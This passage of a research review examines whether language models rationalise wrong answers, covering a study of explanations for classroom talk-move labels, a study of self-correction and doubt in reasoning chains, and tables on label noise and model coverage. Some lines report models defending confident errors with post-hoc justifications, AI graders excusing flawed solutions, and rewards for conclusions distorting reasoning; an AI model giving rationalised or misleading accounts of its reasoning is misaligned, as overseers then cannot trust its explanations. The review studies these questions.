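The fifth model, Gemma-4-E4B, rose from 0% to 35%, but its first score came from a failure to use the required words.

The drop suggests that the models partly worked out the effect of a fact from the answer they had just given. That would literally be post hoc, but not necessarily a rationalisation, because anyone who has just changed an answer from "yes" to "no" can sensibly infer that the new fact weakened the case. Answering first may also have given the models a useful intermediate step. Qwen3-32B's bias gap grew from 67 to 82 points when the answer came second, which is consistent with this.

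### Explanations of classroom labels

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of a model's reasoning helped distinguish right labels from wrong ones on a task that calls for judgement. This suggests that the models did not defend wrong labels as confidently as right ones. Four commercial models, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled what teachers said in mathematics lessons as "talk moves", such as pressing a student for reasons or restating an answer. Trained educators supplied the reference labels.

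The dataset contains 30,300 model labels, each with a short explanation. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the explanations to predict whether each label was right scored an F1 of 0.83 on lessons not in its training data. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of positive cases the classifier identifies.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting the positive class would give an F1 score of 0.70. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 54% of the test labels were in that class. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the positive class is right labels or wrong ones. The classifier caught 76% of the wrong labels if "positive" means right, and 85% if it means wrong.

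The classifier may also have learned which talk moves the models tend to get wrong, since explanations often describe the move the model chose. When Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each move, F1 was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy but 0.48 for pressing for reasoning.

Explanations of wrong labels contained more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", and were usually longer. This counts against the idea that models always defend errors in confident language. But a hedging word doesn't always express the model's own doubt. In one explanation of a wrong label, Gemini wrote that the teacher was clarifying that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". The researchers treat "might" as a sign of Gemini's doubt, although it belongs to the student's question about a floating object.

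The result also does not rule out confident rationalisation. The classifier missed between 15% and 24% of the wrong labels, and some of those may have had firm, well-worded explanations. Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder to detect than those by GPT-5 and o3, so how well wording signals an error depends on the model. The researchers asked for a brief justification with each label, not a chain of reasoning to reach it, and did not measure how confident the models were beforehand.

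### Doubt, self-correction and right answers

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* asks a similar question about full chains. The researchers collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on text and image tasks. GPT-4o judged which behaviours each response showed, such as correcting a step or expressing doubt. They then calculated what they call lift:

lift = *P*(right answer | behaviour present) − *P*(right answer | behaviour absent)

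| Behaviour | Share of responses, reasoning models | Share of responses, other models | Lift on text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 points |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 point |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 points |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | Similar to other models | Similar to reasoning models | +80 points |

Reasoning models showed far more visible deliberation, but it only weakly indicated whether their answers were right. The huge lift for well-fitted confidence is partly a product of the method, because the judge had the correct answer and could easily label a firm statement overconfident when the model's answer was wrong. The judge rarely credited lucky guesses with well-fitted confidence, which suggests that its ratings didn't depend only on the final answer, but the same judge also decided which answers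 were lucky.

Difficulty explains some of the link between doubt and error. Among several attempts by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model at the same mathematics problem, doubt no longer predicted whether the answer was right, but attempts with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without. The classroom study did not make this kind of comparison, so its hedging words may partly reflect how difficult the utterances were.

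The value of reasoning again varied by task. Among responses in which the judge found a fault, reasoning models still reached the right answer 41% of the time on competition mathematics, compared with 18% for other models. On a set of logic questions, reasoning models did so 11% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* calls reaching the right answer despite a fault "recovery", but the faults include shortcuts and lucky guesses. A model that skips a step and answers correctly hasn't corrected an error, and the models without reasoning training took more shortcuts on the logic questions.

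For the label flips mentioned earlier, the researchers randomly reversed 5% to 20% of GPT-4o's marks for whether a behaviour was present, then recalculated lift 1,000 times. They did not change the answer keys or retrain any model. The ranking of behaviours changed little, which shows that it is robust to random mistakes by the judge. The check does not test for systematic mistakes, such as those caused by seeing the answer.

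A small experiment used prompts to change model behaviour. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 84.8% with an ordinary prompt and 80.2% when told to express doubt at every step. It scored 90.6% when told to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right methods for the subject and notice missing information. Because that last prompt changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show that confidence alone caused the gain. The lower score when the model had to express doubt shows that adding hedging words is not a way to make a model revise well.

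### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

Much of the evidence about confidence, rationalisation and training comes from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger and newer models appear mainly in studies that add no label noise:

| Finding | Main models | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers tend to survive | Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, OLMo2-7B | Everyday knowledge, algebra |
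| Reasoning overturns first guesses | DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled 14B model | Letter counting, puzzles, mathematics |
| About half of wrong answers look honest | Four superseded models | Logic, facts, algebra, biology |
| Graders excuse flawed solutions | Nine reasoning models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 | Mathematics |
| Flipped labels in prompts change answers | DeepSeek-R1, open models of 1B to 12B | Sentiment, news topics |
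| Wrong training labels lower accuracy | GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-2-7B | Sentiment, questions, translation |
| Wrong labels weaken reinforcement learning | Mostly open models of 3B to 8B | Mathematics, code, science |
| Rewards for conclusions distort reasoning | Llama 3 8B | Advice and choices |

Where the noise occurs also tends to vary with the type of task. Researchers have mostly studied flipped labels in prompts using sentiment and topic classification, and wrong labels in rewards using mathematics and code, where a program can check answers. Any apparent difference between the effects of the two kinds of noise may therefore be due to the tasks. Systematic label errors are most likely on tasks that require judgement, such as detecting sarcasm, but the reinforcement learning studies hardly cover these tasks.

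Some results depend on model size. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, the lift for self-correction on visual mathematics fell from 30 points in a 2-billion-parameter model to 6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models may make fewer errors that self-correction can fix, so a repair rate measured on a small model may not apply to them.

Newer or larger models do not always revise more readily, either. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap of any model in *DERELAB* on default rules, far larger than that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen models tolerated wrong rewards in mathematics better than Llama models did, a difference between model families that size alone does not explain.

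The grading tests on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 do not show how often those models defend their own confident errors, or how training on wrong labels would affect them. Estimates from a 7-billion-parameter model could be too high or too low for these models. Their developers are best placed to find out, because they control the training data and can read the full chains.
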